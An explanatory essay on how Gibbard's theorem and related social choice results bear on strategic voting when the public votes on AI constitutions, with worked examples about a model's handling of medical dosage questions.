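# Public votes on AI model behaviour and strategic voting: how far Gibbard's theorem applies to collectively written AI constitutions

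## How the public can be asked to choose an AI system's principles

An AI constitution is a written set of principles that a developer trains an AI model to follow. Some developers call this document a model specification. The models here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The principles cover when a model should refuse a request, how honest it has to be, and whose instructions it should follow when two people want different things. Company staff write these texts today, but several researchers, and to a degree the companies themselves, think the public should have a say, in some versions by vote. Voting raises an old problem from the theory of elections, which is that voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by voting for something other than what they most want.

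### The text and its use in training

The wording of a constitution matters because developers use it to produce training material. According to McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, a constitution plays a role in the choice of training data, in the examples used for fine-tuning (a later round of training on selected material) and in which behaviour is rewarded. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, Claude itself uses the text to generate data that helps later models learn the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, answers in line with it, and rankings of possible answers. To produce a ranking, a model might receive a question about the dose of a painkiller with two candidate answers, and pick the one that fits the text better. Training then makes answers of that sort more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF),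 people make such comparisons themselves, whereas here a sentence in the constitution replaces a very large number of individual human judgements.

There is some evidence that a different constitution produces a different model. *Beyond Preferences* (January 2026) compares models aligned to two constitutions, each learned by a different method. It reports little difference on benchmarks but consistent differences of theme, with one model putting much more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination. The finding is qualitative, so it doesn't show how large an effect rewording one principle would have, but it suggests that benchmark scores are a poor way to find out whether a vote changed anything.

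### Who writes these documents now

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the current version of Anthropic's constitution, was published in January 2026. It lists five people by name as authors, followed by "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and acknowledges external reviewers. Anthropic has since held talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, Anthropic hopes these conversations "might inform" the constitution's content, but this wording doesn't commit it to making any changes.

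OpenAI first released its Model Spec in 2024. Any employee can comment or propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final version, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Outsiders can send feedback or publish criticism, and OpenAI also gathers public input, which it calls "collective alignment", as it did in 2025. The Spec includes sample prompts with acceptable and unacceptable answers, so it reads rather like case law, whereas Anthropic's constitution reads more like a philosophical essay.

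Microsoft joined them on 14 September 2026 with a draft code of conduct for its own models, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026). According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), the company had worked on it for five to six months, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the draft runs to 37 pages and should guide model development from 2027. Microsoft opened a public consultation on the draft.

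No binding public vote on an AI constitution exists. In *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, Frazier (2026) wrote in August that society had established no inclusive and representative process for contesting these documents, and that the labs' participatory experiments fell short of one. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot or add their own, but only as an experiment. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, in Tech Policy Press, proposes making a Council's constitutions a condition of US federal contracts, but developers could still decline the contracts.

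People have little reason to vote strategically when a company can ignore the result. Any honest voting in the exercises so far is therefore weak evidence of how the same people would vote if the company had to follow the result.

### The steps of a constitution-writing process

The 2023 exercise used Collective Constitutional AI, a two-stage method described in the 2024 paper of the same name. The first stage gathers public preferences into a constitution through Polis, an online platform where participants submit short statements and vote on them. The second fine-tunes a model to follow that constitution. Because so much happens before fine-tuning, it helps, when studying influence, to divide the first stage into six steps and treat training separately.

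1. Who takes part. The organiser chooses whom to invite, and people choose whether to turn up. A campaign that persuades its supporters to register has influenced the result before anyone marks a ballot.

2. Who proposes. Someone has to write the options, and whoever does so can leave one out, or split a popular one into two rivals. The scope of the question is open too. Frazier raises the possibility that on contested matters there is no correct set of values to vote on, and that the public should only set the bounds within which models may differ.

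3. Discussion. Participants choose which reasons to give and how strongly to put them. Someone who could live with a compromise may call it unacceptable in the hope of a better offer.

4. Ballots. Each voter chooses what to mark. The organiser chooses what voters can see beforehand, such as a running total, and this affects how well they can guess what everyone else will do.

5. Counting. Somebody picks the rule that turns ballots into a winner, including the rule for ties.

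6. Editing. Winning statements overlap, clash and leave things vague, so an editor has to choose words. "Answer with cautions" could become one sentence of warning or a page of them. A developer can also settle a topic outside the main document: Anthropic gives Claude supplementary guidelines on subjects such as medical advice. It wants these never to conflict with the constitution, but a good deal can vary without any conflict.

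7. Training. The developer chooses how to teach the text, and the teaching is imperfect. OpenAI lists several reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec: training lags behind revisions, it sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, it can't cover every situation, and a model may generalise in unintended ways. Askell and colleagues give an example of the last problem. A rule always to recommend professional help on emotional topics might teach a model that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

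Because of the last two steps, it matters whether a voter treats the text or the model's behaviour as the outcome. Voters who care about behaviour have to guess how editing and training will affect it. A person who wants answers with a few cautions, but expects a nervous editor to add many more, might vote for full answers.

How easily the public can vote on a constitution also depends on its form. Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles, which is easy to put to a vote item by item. The 2026 text mostly explains how to weigh considerations against each other, because Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgement to laying down strict rules. It is much less clear how to put that kind of text on a ballot. A public vote may therefore push a developer back towards short, separate rules.

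### Seven voters and a question about medicine

Medical advice is a realistic subject for a vote. McMullan and Frazier note that Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models, in their documents, to be careful with it, while Askell and colleagues also warn against "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". Suppose seven people are deciding how a model should handle questions about medical dosage. The options are to refuse (A), answer with cautions (B), or answer fully (C). Their real preferences are as follows.

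| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A (refuse) | B (answer with cautions) | C (answer fully) |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | C | A |

They use plurality voting: each person names one option, and the option that most people name wins. Ties go to A.

If everyone names their favourite, A gets three votes, C gets three and B gets one. The tie-break makes A the winner, so the model refuses, which is the lone B voter's last choice. If that voter names C instead and the other six vote as before, C wins by four votes to three, and the B voter gets their second choice.

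A *sincere ballot* is the ballot that states a voter's real preferences, which requires a convention about what honest voting is. Under plurality, the convention is that voters name their favourite, so the lone voter's sincere ballot is a vote for B. If voters could instead approve of as many options as they liked, this same person could honestly approve of B alone or of both B and C, and someone would have to stipulate which of those counts as sincere.

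A *strategic ballot* differs from the voter's sincere one because the voter expects it to produce a better outcome. For example, a voter who prefers another option might vote for C for this reason. If the voter had come to prefer C during the discussion, the same vote would have been sincere, so nobody can identify a strategic ballot from the paper alone.

The trick works only because the voter is pivotal, meaning that their ballot changes the outcome, and they need some knowledge of the other votes to see this. If the other six had split two, two and two, a vote for B would have made B the winner, while a vote for C would have elected C instead. So the lone voter has no dominant strategy, meaning an action that serves them at least as well as any other whatever the others do. A rule is *strategyproof* if reporting one's real preferences is always a dominant strategy, for every voter and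 every set of preferences they might have. A single counterexample shows that a rule is not strategyproof, and this is one for plurality with three options. The standard is demanding, since plurality fails it here even though none of the other six could have gained by changing their own ballot alone.

The strategic vote is not obviously bad. Four of the seven prefer C to A, so the false ballot produced a result that a majority likes better than the honest one. But the tally now misrepresents what people want, because it shows four people in favour of full answers and nobody in favour of cautions. This might not matter much in an election for mayor, but an AI developer may be misled if it uses the tally to edit the text or decide how strongly to train on it.

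Discussion could change the result again. If the lone voter announces a plan to vote for C, the three A voters have a reason to offer to vote for B if the lone voter does too. B would then win by four votes to three, which all four prefer to a win for C. If the ballots are secret, the deal depends on trust.

The organiser can also change the result, even if all seven voters are honest. If the organiser removes B, which has only one vote, C beats A by four to three, but if C is removed instead, B beats A by the same margin. The choice of counting rule can also change the result. Under instant-runoff voting, the option with the fewest first choices drops out and its ballots pass to their next choice, so B drops out and C wins. Under a rule that compares the options in pairs, B wins because it beats each of the others by four to three. Each of the three options can therefore win on the same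 honest opinions.

Under majority rule, voters choosing between two options have no reason to vote strategically, because voting for the option they like less can never help the one they like more. But whoever picks the two options has a great deal of control over the result.

### Two questions

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that other voting rules share plurality's problem. Roughly, if a deterministic rule has three or more possible outcomes, allows voters to hold any preferences, and gives no single person control, a voter's best ballot will sometimes depend on how others vote. The theorem plainly covers the seven voters. It is harder to judge whether it applies to the full process of writing an AI constitution, because people talk before they vote, staff rewrite what wins, and training adds effects that nobody chose. Opinions about AI principles may also be less varied than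 the theorem assumes.

The voters will also live under what they choose, since the seven may well ask the same model about their own medicines or their children's. This may change which preferences they have and how much they care about the outcome, but Gibbard's theorem seems to apply either way, because it doesn't depend on why people prefer what they prefer. OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which a user can. If refusal is only a default, the three people who wanted full answers can lose the vote and still instruct the model to answer them, so they have less at stake than they would under a hard rule.

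## What Gibbard's theorem says and how it is proved

Under plurality, the lone B voter had no dominant strategy. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson suspected in 1961 that every voting procedure has this flaw, but they could prove something like it only for one class of procedures, majority games (Vlek, *Allan Gibbard*, 2009). In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) settled the question for every significant voting system in which chance plays no role by proving a more general theorem about game forms. The general theorem is the useful one for AI constitutions because so much of the writing process doesn't involve ballots.

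### The statement

A game form is a rule that turns everyone's chosen actions into an outcome, with no information about what anyone wants. Suppose there are n people. Person i has a set Sᵢ of available actions, which Gibbard calls strategies, and X is the set of possible outcomes. A game form is then a function

g : S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ → X

For the seven voters, each Sᵢ contains three actions (name A, name B, name C), X contains the three policies, and g is the instruction to count the votes and give ties to A. Adding the voters' preferences would turn this game form into a game. Miller (2007), in *Power in Game Forms*, considers game forms the right way to represent voting procedures and constitutions. This makes sense because the rules stay the same while the voters and their preferences change.

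Gibbard calls a game form *straightforward* if every person has a dominant strategy for any way they might rank the outcomes. (Miller requires only an "undominated" strategy, which is too weak. The lone voter has two undominated votes, B and C, but neither is dominant.) A game form is dictatorial if one person has, for each possible outcome, a strategy that produces it whatever everyone else does.

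The theorem is that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes is dictatorial.

An option on the ballot that can never win doesn't count towards the three. The converse of the theorem is false, since a dictatorial game form need not be straightforward. For example, a company that can either impose its own text or let a vote decide is a dictator in Gibbard's sense, even if it always lets the vote decide. When it does, the voters have the usual reasons to vote strategically. AI developers are roughly in this company's position today.

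### The proof

Suppose that g is straightforward and has at least three possible outcomes. The task is to find the dictator.

Suppose an assistant asks everyone for their ranking and plays a dominant strategy for it on their behalf, always the same one for a given person and ranking. This produces a new rule, v, which goes from rankings to an outcome. Nobody can gain by giving the assistant a false ranking, because that could only make it play a different action, and no other action ever beats the one that is dominant for the person's true ranking. So v is strategyproof, even if g didn't involve rankings.

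The proof relies on the fact that if everyone ranks some group of outcomes above all the rest, the outcome of v is in that group. The argument for this starts from any set of actions that produces an outcome in the group, then switches people one at a time to the dominant strategy for their own ranking. Each switch gives that person an outcome at least as good as the one before, which must also be in the group because they rank everything outside it lower.

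The proof then builds a ranking for society as a whole. For any two outcomes x and y, it moves both to the top of everyone's list, keeping each person's own order between them. All other outcomes go below them in one fixed order shared by everyone, and that order also breaks the tie for anyone indifferent between x and y. By the fact above, v must now pick x or y. If it picks x, society ranks x above y. Repeating this for every pair gives a complete set of comparisons.

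Gibbard then uses the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns methods for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a social ranking. Vlek lists the theorem's four conditions under Gibbard's names for them.

- Scope: the method works for every combination of individual rankings and always yields a consistent ranking.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
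- Pairwise determination: society's order of x and y depends only on how individuals order x and y. Economists usually call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences society always follows.

Arrow proved that no method meets all four conditions. The social ranking built from v meets unanimity because if everyone prefers x to y, x is alone at the top of every raised list and v must pick x. The ranking also meets pairwise determination because the only information the raised lists contain about individual opinions is how each person ranks x against y.

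Consistency takes more work, because we have to rule out a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. If we raise all three to the top of everyone's list, keeping each person's own order, one of them wins, say x. We then go through the voters one at a time and drop y out of the top group, so that each list begins with x and z. If one of these changes made some other outcome w win, w would have to be above x on that voter's new list, since otherwise someone who really held the new ranking would do better by handing in the old one. Only z can be above x on the new list, so w would be z. But then z was above x on the old list too, and someone who really held the old ranking would gain by handing in the new one. A strategyproof rule allows neither, so x keeps winning and therefore beats z. The same argument, dropping z instead of y, shows that x beats y. The winner of the three-way contest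 therefore beats both of the others, which rules out a cycle, because every outcome in a cycle loses to one of the others.

This step of the proof fails for plurality. When the seven vote honestly, A wins the three-way contest but loses to both B and C head to head. Moving B out of the top group changes only the lone voter's ballot, from B to C, and C wins. That change is the same as the strategic vote in the earlier example.

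The social ranking meets the first three conditions, so it must break the fourth and have a dictator, k. We still have to show that k also controls g. Let k play the dominant strategy for a ranking with x on top, and suppose the others do something that makes y win. Give each of the others a ranking with y on top, and switch them one by one to the dominant strategies for those rankings. Since y is now their favourite, y keeps winning. By the kind of argument used against cycles, y also keeps winning if x and y move to the top of every ranking. But then society ranks y above x although k prefers x, which contradicts k being a dictator. So x wins whatever the others do, and the same argument works for every other outcome.

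The proof requires that people be free to hold any preferences, because it repeatedly moves pairs of outcomes to the top of everyone's list. Moving A and C to the top produces lists that rank both refusing and answering fully above answering with cautions. If nobody could hold such preferences, the proof would fail at this step, and limits of this sort are one way to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

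### Honest ballots

Ranked ballots are a special case. Gibbard (1977) states in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that any scheme that uses ranked ballots, without chance, to select a single option is manipulable, dictatorial, or limited to at most two possible outcomes. The economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently, so the result is named after both. It follows quickly from the theorem about game forms. If submitting one's real ranking were always a dominant strategy, every voter would always have one, and the scheme would be straightforward.

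The Borda count gives an example. With three options, it awards two points for each first place and one for each second. Suppose four of seven people rank the policies B, A, C and the other three rank them A, B, C. B wins by 11 points to 10. But if one A supporter moves C up to second place, B drops to 10 points and ties with A, which wins on the tie-break.

That ballot is false because it doesn't match the voter's actual preference order. The two can be compared directly because Endriss (2023), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, treats both as rankings of the options. A set of approvals or a speech in a meeting isn't a ranking, so what counts as honest there depends on a convention.

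Gibbard's general theorem does not assume sincere ballots. Vlek explains that manipulability is a property of a game form together with n functions, one for each person, that pick out the honest strategy for each ranking the person might hold, so a game form alone can't be manipulable. Miller thinks Gibbard "neatly" sidestepped the question of what dishonest voting is. If a game form has three possible outcomes and no dictator, then some person, with some preferences, has no action that is best against everything the others might do. So however honesty is defined, that person's honest action will sometimes serve them worse than another action would.

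### Approvals, scores and discussion

Approval voting shows that strategic voting need not involve lying. Suppose ties go to whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and the lone voter prefers B, then C, then A. If the other six each approve only their favourite, giving A three approvals and C three, the lone voter should approve both B and C, which makes C win instead of A. But if the other six give A one approval, B two and C three, the lone voter should approve only B, which ties B with C and makes B win, whereas approving both would make C win. Both ballots are honest on any reasonable view, but the voter can't tell which is better without guessing how the others will vote.

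Scores from 0 to 10 only add more strategies to each Sᵢ, and the proof never looks at what a strategy consists of. Votes to agree or disagree with statements, as on Polis, may seem safer, because a majority vote on a single statement has two outcomes. But a list of ten statements can produce 1,024 different texts. Someone might want the model to give dosages only if it also has to state the risks. Whether this person should agree with the statement about dosages then depends on how others vote on the one about risks. (Honest voting is safe here if everyone has separable preferences, but the theorem allows people to have any preferences.)

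A game form can also include discussion. Pycia and Troyan (2023) model a group's choice among outcomes that affect all its members as a game played over time, in which people's decisions along the way determine the outcome. In such a game, a strategy is a complete plan of what to say and do in every situation that might arise. The lone voter could plan to announce a vote for C, accept if the A supporters offer to switch to B, and vote for C if they don't. Another plan would be to say nothing and vote for B. Each Sᵢ is then an enormous set, but the function from everybody's plans to the outcome is still a game form.

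The model leaves out persuasion. The theorem is about whether a plan serves a fixed set of preferences, so it doesn't cover how discussion changes what people want. But discussion eventually ends, and people vote with the preferences they then have. From then on, the process is itself a game form, so persuasion can't remove the problem of strategic voting from the ballot, although it might bring people's preferences close enough together that the problem stops mattering.

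### Editors and training runs

After the count, an editor writes the text and a developer trains the model on it. Gibbard's theorem still applies with these added steps if the editor always produces the same text from the same tally and training always produces the same behaviour from the same text. Counting, editing and training then make up a single game form, a rule that goes from the voters' actions to the model's behaviour. If at least three behaviours are possible and no single voter controls which one results, at least one voter lacks a dominant strategy.

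If the editor may write anything, the editor is the dictator, and the theorem places no further restriction on the process. But voters generally have some idea of how an editor will behave. If we treat the editor's plan as fixed, including how it responds to different tallies, the process becomes a game form among the voters, and the theorem applies again. Ignoring the votes would prevent strategic voting most thoroughly, because no ballot could then affect the result.

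Gibbard's theorem allows strategyproof rules with two outcomes, but a two-outcome rule can still reward strategic voting if the options are merged at the wrong stage. Suppose that people vote by plurality on A, B and C, and the editor then writes the same sentence about answering with cautions whether B or C wins, leaving only two possible outcomes. If everyone votes honestly, A still wins, although four of the seven voters prefer the merged policy. The lone voter can still change the result by voting for C. If the organiser had merged B and C before the vote, everyone would have faced a simple majority choice with no reason to vote strategically.

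A model's behaviour can vary by tiny degrees, so it may seem to have infinitely many possible outcomes. Codognato (2007), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Infinite Sets of Outcomes*, shows that no game form with infinitely many outcomes is straightforward. A person could have preferences with no best outcome, always wanting slightly more caution than whatever is on offer, and then even a dictator would have no best action. This is a technical point, since there are only finitely many texts of limited length.

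### Leaving part of the decision to chance

Real training runs usually involve some randomness, for example in the order of the training examples, and an organiser might toss a coin to break ties. The 1973 theorem doesn't cover these cases. Gibbard argued that it makes no sense to ask whether a rule with ties is manipulable until one knows how the ties are broken, and if a coin breaks them, the voters are choosing among lotteries.

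In the 1977 paper he therefore studied rules that turn ranked ballots into a probability for each option. He assumed that voters compare lotteries by expected utility, meaning that each voter assigns a number to every option and values a lottery at the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. One strategyproof rule of this kind is to draw one ballot at random and enact its first choice. Another is to draw two options at random and enact the one that a majority of ballots rank higher. Tossing a coin to choose between these two methods is also strategyproof. For the seven voters, the chances are as follows.

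| Method | A (refuse) | B (answer with cautions) | C (answer fully) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a ballot | 3/7 | 1/7 | 3/7 |
| Draw a pair, then majority vote | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Coin toss between the two methods | 9/42 | 17/42 | 16/42 |

Gibbard called these examples "unattractive", then proved that the alternatives are not much better. Every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over rules of two types. In a *unilateral* rule only one voter's ballot has any effect, and in a *duple* rule only two fixed options can ever win. Drawing a pair does fairly well in the table, where it gives the largest share to B, which beats both rivals head to head. But even if all seven people ranked B first, the draw could leave it out, and one of the others would win. With 100 candidate texts, any given text has only a 2% chance of being in the pair.

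Suppose a voting rule must never choose an option if everyone prefers some other option to it. Gibbard credits the economist Hugo Sonnenschein with showing that, with three or more options, the only strategyproof rules that meet this condition are lotteries over dictators. If the rule must also treat all voters alike, each voter has the same chance of being drawn as dictator. This is *random dictatorship*, the ballots-in-a-hat method. It is fair before the draw, but if Anthropic had used it for its 2023 exercise, the favourite text of one person out of about 1,000 would have become the constitution.

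Random dictatorship also never chooses a compromise that is nobody's first choice, whoever is drawn, even if everyone would prefer it to the lottery. Suppose three people want A, four want C, and all seven have B as a close second choice, worth 0.9 to them if their favourite is worth 1 and their last choice 0. A has a 3/7 chance of winning and C a 4/7 chance, so the lottery is worth about 0.43 to the A supporters and 0.57 to the C supporters. Everybody would be much better off with B for certain, but B can't win. Gibbard used a construction like this to prove that any strategyproof rule that never passes over such a compromise must have an outright dictator. Missing these compromises seems to me a serious drawback when writing a constitution, because finding them is much of the purpose of a public process.

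Adding only a little randomness to a voting rule doesn't avoid this result. Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, shows that a rule that leaves little to chance and respects unanimity is either manipulable or dictatorial. Brandt, Lederer and Romen note in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that no strategyproof lottery rule can guarantee victory to an option that beats every other one head to head. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the 1977 theorem from ranked ballots to all game forms with finitely many options, people and strategies. If every person always has a dominant strategy and uses it, the game form again amounts to a lottery over unilateral and duple ones. So following a discussion and a vote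 with a random training run doesn't avoid the problem either.

Ties in voters' rankings are another problem for random dictatorship, and they are likely to be common when the options are slightly different wordings of a principle. Random dictatorship is efficient and strategyproof when voters have strict preferences, but *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of it to rankings with ties keeps both properties, even under a much weaker standard of strategyproofness.

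When one ballot is drawn at random to decide the outcome, the incentive to vote honestly also depends on the assumption that voters maximise expected utility. Suppose there are two voters and one names C. The other likes A best but cares most that the outcome is not left to luck. Naming A gives an even chance of A or C, while naming C guarantees C, so this voter names C. Expected utility rules out such a preference, but it is an understandable one to have about a model's rules on medicine.

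### Rules that return several winners

Many procedures end with a shortlist. For example, a platform might report the five statements with the most support and let staff choose among them. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, point out that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes a single winner, and that earlier extensions to ties assumed all voters agree on how likely each tied option is to win. Voters guessing which statement a company's staff will choose have no reason to agree on these probabilities.

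Their own theorem needs almost no assumptions about ties or about what voters believe. It counts a false ballot as manipulation only if the voter profits whatever lottery is used to break the tie, according to *Strategic Manipulability without Resoluteness or Shared Beliefs* (2009), a set of slides on the proof. The result can be pictured with an optimist, who judges a shortlist by the option on it that they like best, and a pessimist, who judges it by the one they like least. If there are at least three options, the rule treats all voters alike, and every option can win, then either an optimist or a pessimist will sometimes gain from a false ballot, or the shortlist always includes every voter's favourite. Such a rule hardly decides anything, and drawing one ballot at random to choose from its shortlist gives random dictatorship again.

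If all the winning statements go into the constitution together, there is no tie to resolve. The whole set is then a single outcome, and the 1973 theorem applies to it directly.

### Frequency and harm

Gibbard's theorem guarantees at least one situation in which someone lacks a safe ballot. It does not show how often such situations arise, which has to be calculated or simulated. Under the Borda count, for instance, the original seven voters would choose B, and none of them could do better by changing only their own ballot. The theorem also concerns what one person can do. Dowding and van Hees (2006), in *In Praise of Manipulation*, observe that in the 2000 US presidential election almost certainly no single supporter of Ralph Nader could have changed the result by switching to Al Gore. They add that to manipulate a vote successfully, a voter must know everyone else's preferences and how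 the rule works, which is difficult in a large population.

The theorem also doesn't show that strategic voting is harmful. Dowding and van Hees distinguish two kinds of strategic ballot. The lone plurality voter who names C is trying to get C elected, as the best achievable result, which they call sincere manipulation. The Borda voter who moves C into second place doesn't want C to win and is only trying to stop B from winning. Dowding and van Hees show that this insincere kind of manipulation never helps a voter under plurality rules, so an organiser who mainly objects to dishonesty could take this as an argument for plurality, despite its other faults.

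They also discuss the objections to strategic voting that Satterthwaite raised in his doctoral thesis, including inequality between voters, inefficiency and the concealment of what voters want. They reply that the real problem is unequal information and understanding, and that having a reason to learn about other people's views may be good for a democracy. In a vote on an AI constitution, people with private polling or a contact on the editing staff would be best placed to vote strategically. Publishing a running tally and the editor's instructions would reduce that advantage, but would also make strategic voting easier for everyone.

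## Choosing many principles at once: which preferences make honest voting safe

A constitution contains many principles, and Gibbard's theorem applies to a vote on two or more of them. With m candidate principles, each either included or left out, there are 2^m possible texts. Two principles, P and Q, give four outcomes (both, P alone, Q alone, neither), and twenty give more than a million.

But the theorem assumes that voters may hold any preferences. If everyone's preferences have the right structure, some rules with many outcomes are strategyproof and still have no dictator. In practice, then, it matters whether people's opinions about AI principles have such a structure.

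### A separate vote on each principle

*Voting by Committees* (Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou, 1991) describes the best-known rule of this kind. Each voter names the set of principles they want, which amounts to a yes or no vote on each one. Each principle has its own winning coalitions, the groups of voters whose support is enough to adopt it. A winning coalition must still win if more voters join it. If the rule treats all voters alike, each principle has a quota of yes votes. An organiser could require half the votes for a principle about tone and two-thirds for a principle that no user can override.

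The preferences that make honest voting safe are separable, meaning that a voter's view of one principle doesn't depend on which others are in the text. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) defines a voter's preferences as separable if, for any set of principles y and any principle ω outside it, the voter prefers adding ω to y over leaving y unchanged exactly when ω belongs to the voter's favourite set.

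With such preferences, honest voting is a dominant strategy. If everyone else's ballots stay fixed, a voter's yes or no on ω can change only whether ω is in the text, and if the voter wants ω, adding it improves the text for them whatever else is there. So if we correct any false ballot one principle at a time, each correction either changes nothing or gives the voter a better result.

Barberà and colleagues also proved the converse, that no other kind of rule is strategyproof for all separable preferences if every set of principles has to be attainable. Voting on complete texts can give people a reason to vote strategically. Suppose seven people vote by plurality on whole constitutions. Three favour the text with both P and Q, three favour the empty text, and one favours P alone. Like the lone B voter in the medical example, the last voter has to guess which of the two leading texts to support.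 If the seven vote on each principle separately, P passes by four votes to three and Q fails by the same margin, so the last voter gets their favourite text without guessing.

The argument for honest voting depends only on the voter's own preferences, so someone with separable preferences can safely vote honestly even if nobody else's preferences are separable. An organiser therefore gains something from item-by-item voting even if only part of the public has separable preferences.

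Strategyproofness doesn't guarantee a good result. Suppose there are three principles and three voters, and each voter values a different principle at 3 and the other two at −1 each. If everyone votes honestly, every principle fails by two votes to one, leaving an empty constitution worth 0 to each voter. All three would prefer a constitution with all three principles, which is worth 1 to each. They could agree to vote yes on everything, but if two of them break the deal and vote honestly, those two get 2 each and the third gets −2. So bargains like this need trust, as does the deal between the lone voter and the supporters of refusal.

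Online votes are also vulnerable to people who open several accounts. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) shows that with separable preferences some rules resist this as well, and never leave anyone worse off for taking part. With unrestricted preferences no rule does, at least if any text can win, ballots state only a favourite set and the rule treats all principles alike. Majority voting does not resist false names, since a second account adds a second vote. A rule that lets any single objector block a principle does, because ten objections count for no more than one, but it would adopt almost nothing with a thousand participants.

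### When one principle changes the value of another

Separability often fails in ordinary cases. Suppose principle P requires the model to give exact doses, and principle Q requires it to first ask about the patient's age, weight and other medicines. Voter 1 ranks the two together first. If the model won't ask, this voter would rather it gave no doses, so "neither" comes second and P alone third. Q alone comes last, since the model would ask intrusive questions and then give no figure. For this voter, adding P improves the text if Q is included and worsens it if Q is not.

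There are three voters, and each principle needs two yes votes to pass. Voter 2 votes yes on P and no on Q. The result then depends on voters 1 and 3 as follows.

| Voter 1's ballot | Voter 3 votes no on P, yes on Q | Voter 3 votes no on both |
|---|---|---|
| Yes on both | Both (1st choice) | P alone (3rd) |
| Yes on P only | P alone (3rd) | P alone (3rd) |
| Yes on Q only | Q alone (4th) | Neither (2nd) |
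| No on both | Neither (2nd) | Neither (2nd) |

If voter 3 supports Q, voter 1's single best ballot is yes on both principles. If voter 3 opposes both, Q fails whatever voter 1 does, so voter 1 should vote no on P to avoid getting it alone. No ballot is best in both cases, so voter 1 has to guess how voter 3 will vote. The honest ballot, yes on both, gives voter 1 their third choice, P alone, if voter 3 turns out to oppose both.

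Part of the trouble is that under voting by quotas, voters submit only their favourite set, so voter 1 can't tell the organiser that P is unwelcome without Q. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) calls this kind of rule tops-only. But richer ballots would not make honest voting safe, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies directly if people may rank the four texts in any order and all four can win.

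An organiser who notices the link could put P and Q to the vote as a single item. Majority voting between "both" and "neither" is safe, but voter 2, who wanted P alone, can no longer ask for it. Another option is to vote on P, announce the result, and then vote on Q. This makes the second vote safe, but voter 1 still has to guess during the first vote whether Q will pass later. (Principles can also affect later votes, for example by changing who takes part in them, which matters most to people who will live under the result.)

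### A limited number of places

Even unrelated principles affect each other's chances when they compete for limited space. Suppose a constitution has room for two principles, and the two with the most approvals get in, with ties broken alphabetically. A voter would welcome P, Q and R, but wants P far more than the other two. Without this voter's ballot, Q has five approvals, R has four and P has three. If the voter approves all three, Q and R get in with six and five. If the voter leaves out R, then P and R tie on four, and P takes the second place. The voter therefore gains by hiding their support for a principle they would welcome. The voter's preferences are separable, so the cap alone creates this incentive. *Voting by Committees under Constraints*, by Massó and Barberà, characterises in general the procedures that remain strategyproof when some sets of principles are not allowed.

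The trick depends on the voter liking P more than R. Peters (2021) points out in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* that approval voting with a fixed number of places is strategyproof if voters care only about how many of their approved principles are adopted. Its weakness is that a majority can fill every place. In his example, five voters approve a, b and c, four approve only d, and three places are available. Approval voting adopts a, b and c, so four of the nine voters get nothing they approved.

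Some rules give such groups a share of the principles. Proportional Approval Voting counts a voter's first adopted principle as 1, the second as ½, the third as ⅓ and so on, and picks the set with the highest total across voters. In the example it picks d and two of the others, for a total of 11.5, against about 9.2 for a, b and c. But voters can gain by appearing to have fewer of their principles adopted than they really do. Suppose three voters approve a, b and c, and two approve a, b and d. The rule adopts a, b and c. If one of the last two voters claims to approve only d, it adopts a, b and d, all three principles that voter likes. Peters describes this as free riding, because the voter relies on everyone else to get a and b adopted.

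He proves that no rule avoids the problem, even with weak requirements. His proportionality requirement applies only when any two voters' ballots are either identical or have nothing in common. In that case, with n voters and k places, a principle must get a place if at least n/k voters approve it and nothing else. His strategyproofness requirement is that voters can't leave approved principles off their ballots and, as a result, keep every approved principle they would have had and gain another. The third requirement is that a principle nobody approves can't take a place from one that somebody approves. No rule meets all three if there are at least three places, more candidate principles than places, and a number of voters divisible by the number of places.

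The proof begins with three voters, three places and four principles, a, b, c and d. If the ballots are ab, c and d, proportionality requires c and d, and we can assume the last place goes to a. If the second voter now approves a as well as c, the result must stay the same, because otherwise this voter could get both by hiding their approval of a. If the first voter then approves only b, proportionality requires b and d. The last place must go to c, because if it went to a, a first voter who liked both a and b could get both by hiding their approval of a. A computer search found a chain of such steps that ends in a contradiction and is short enough to check by hand.

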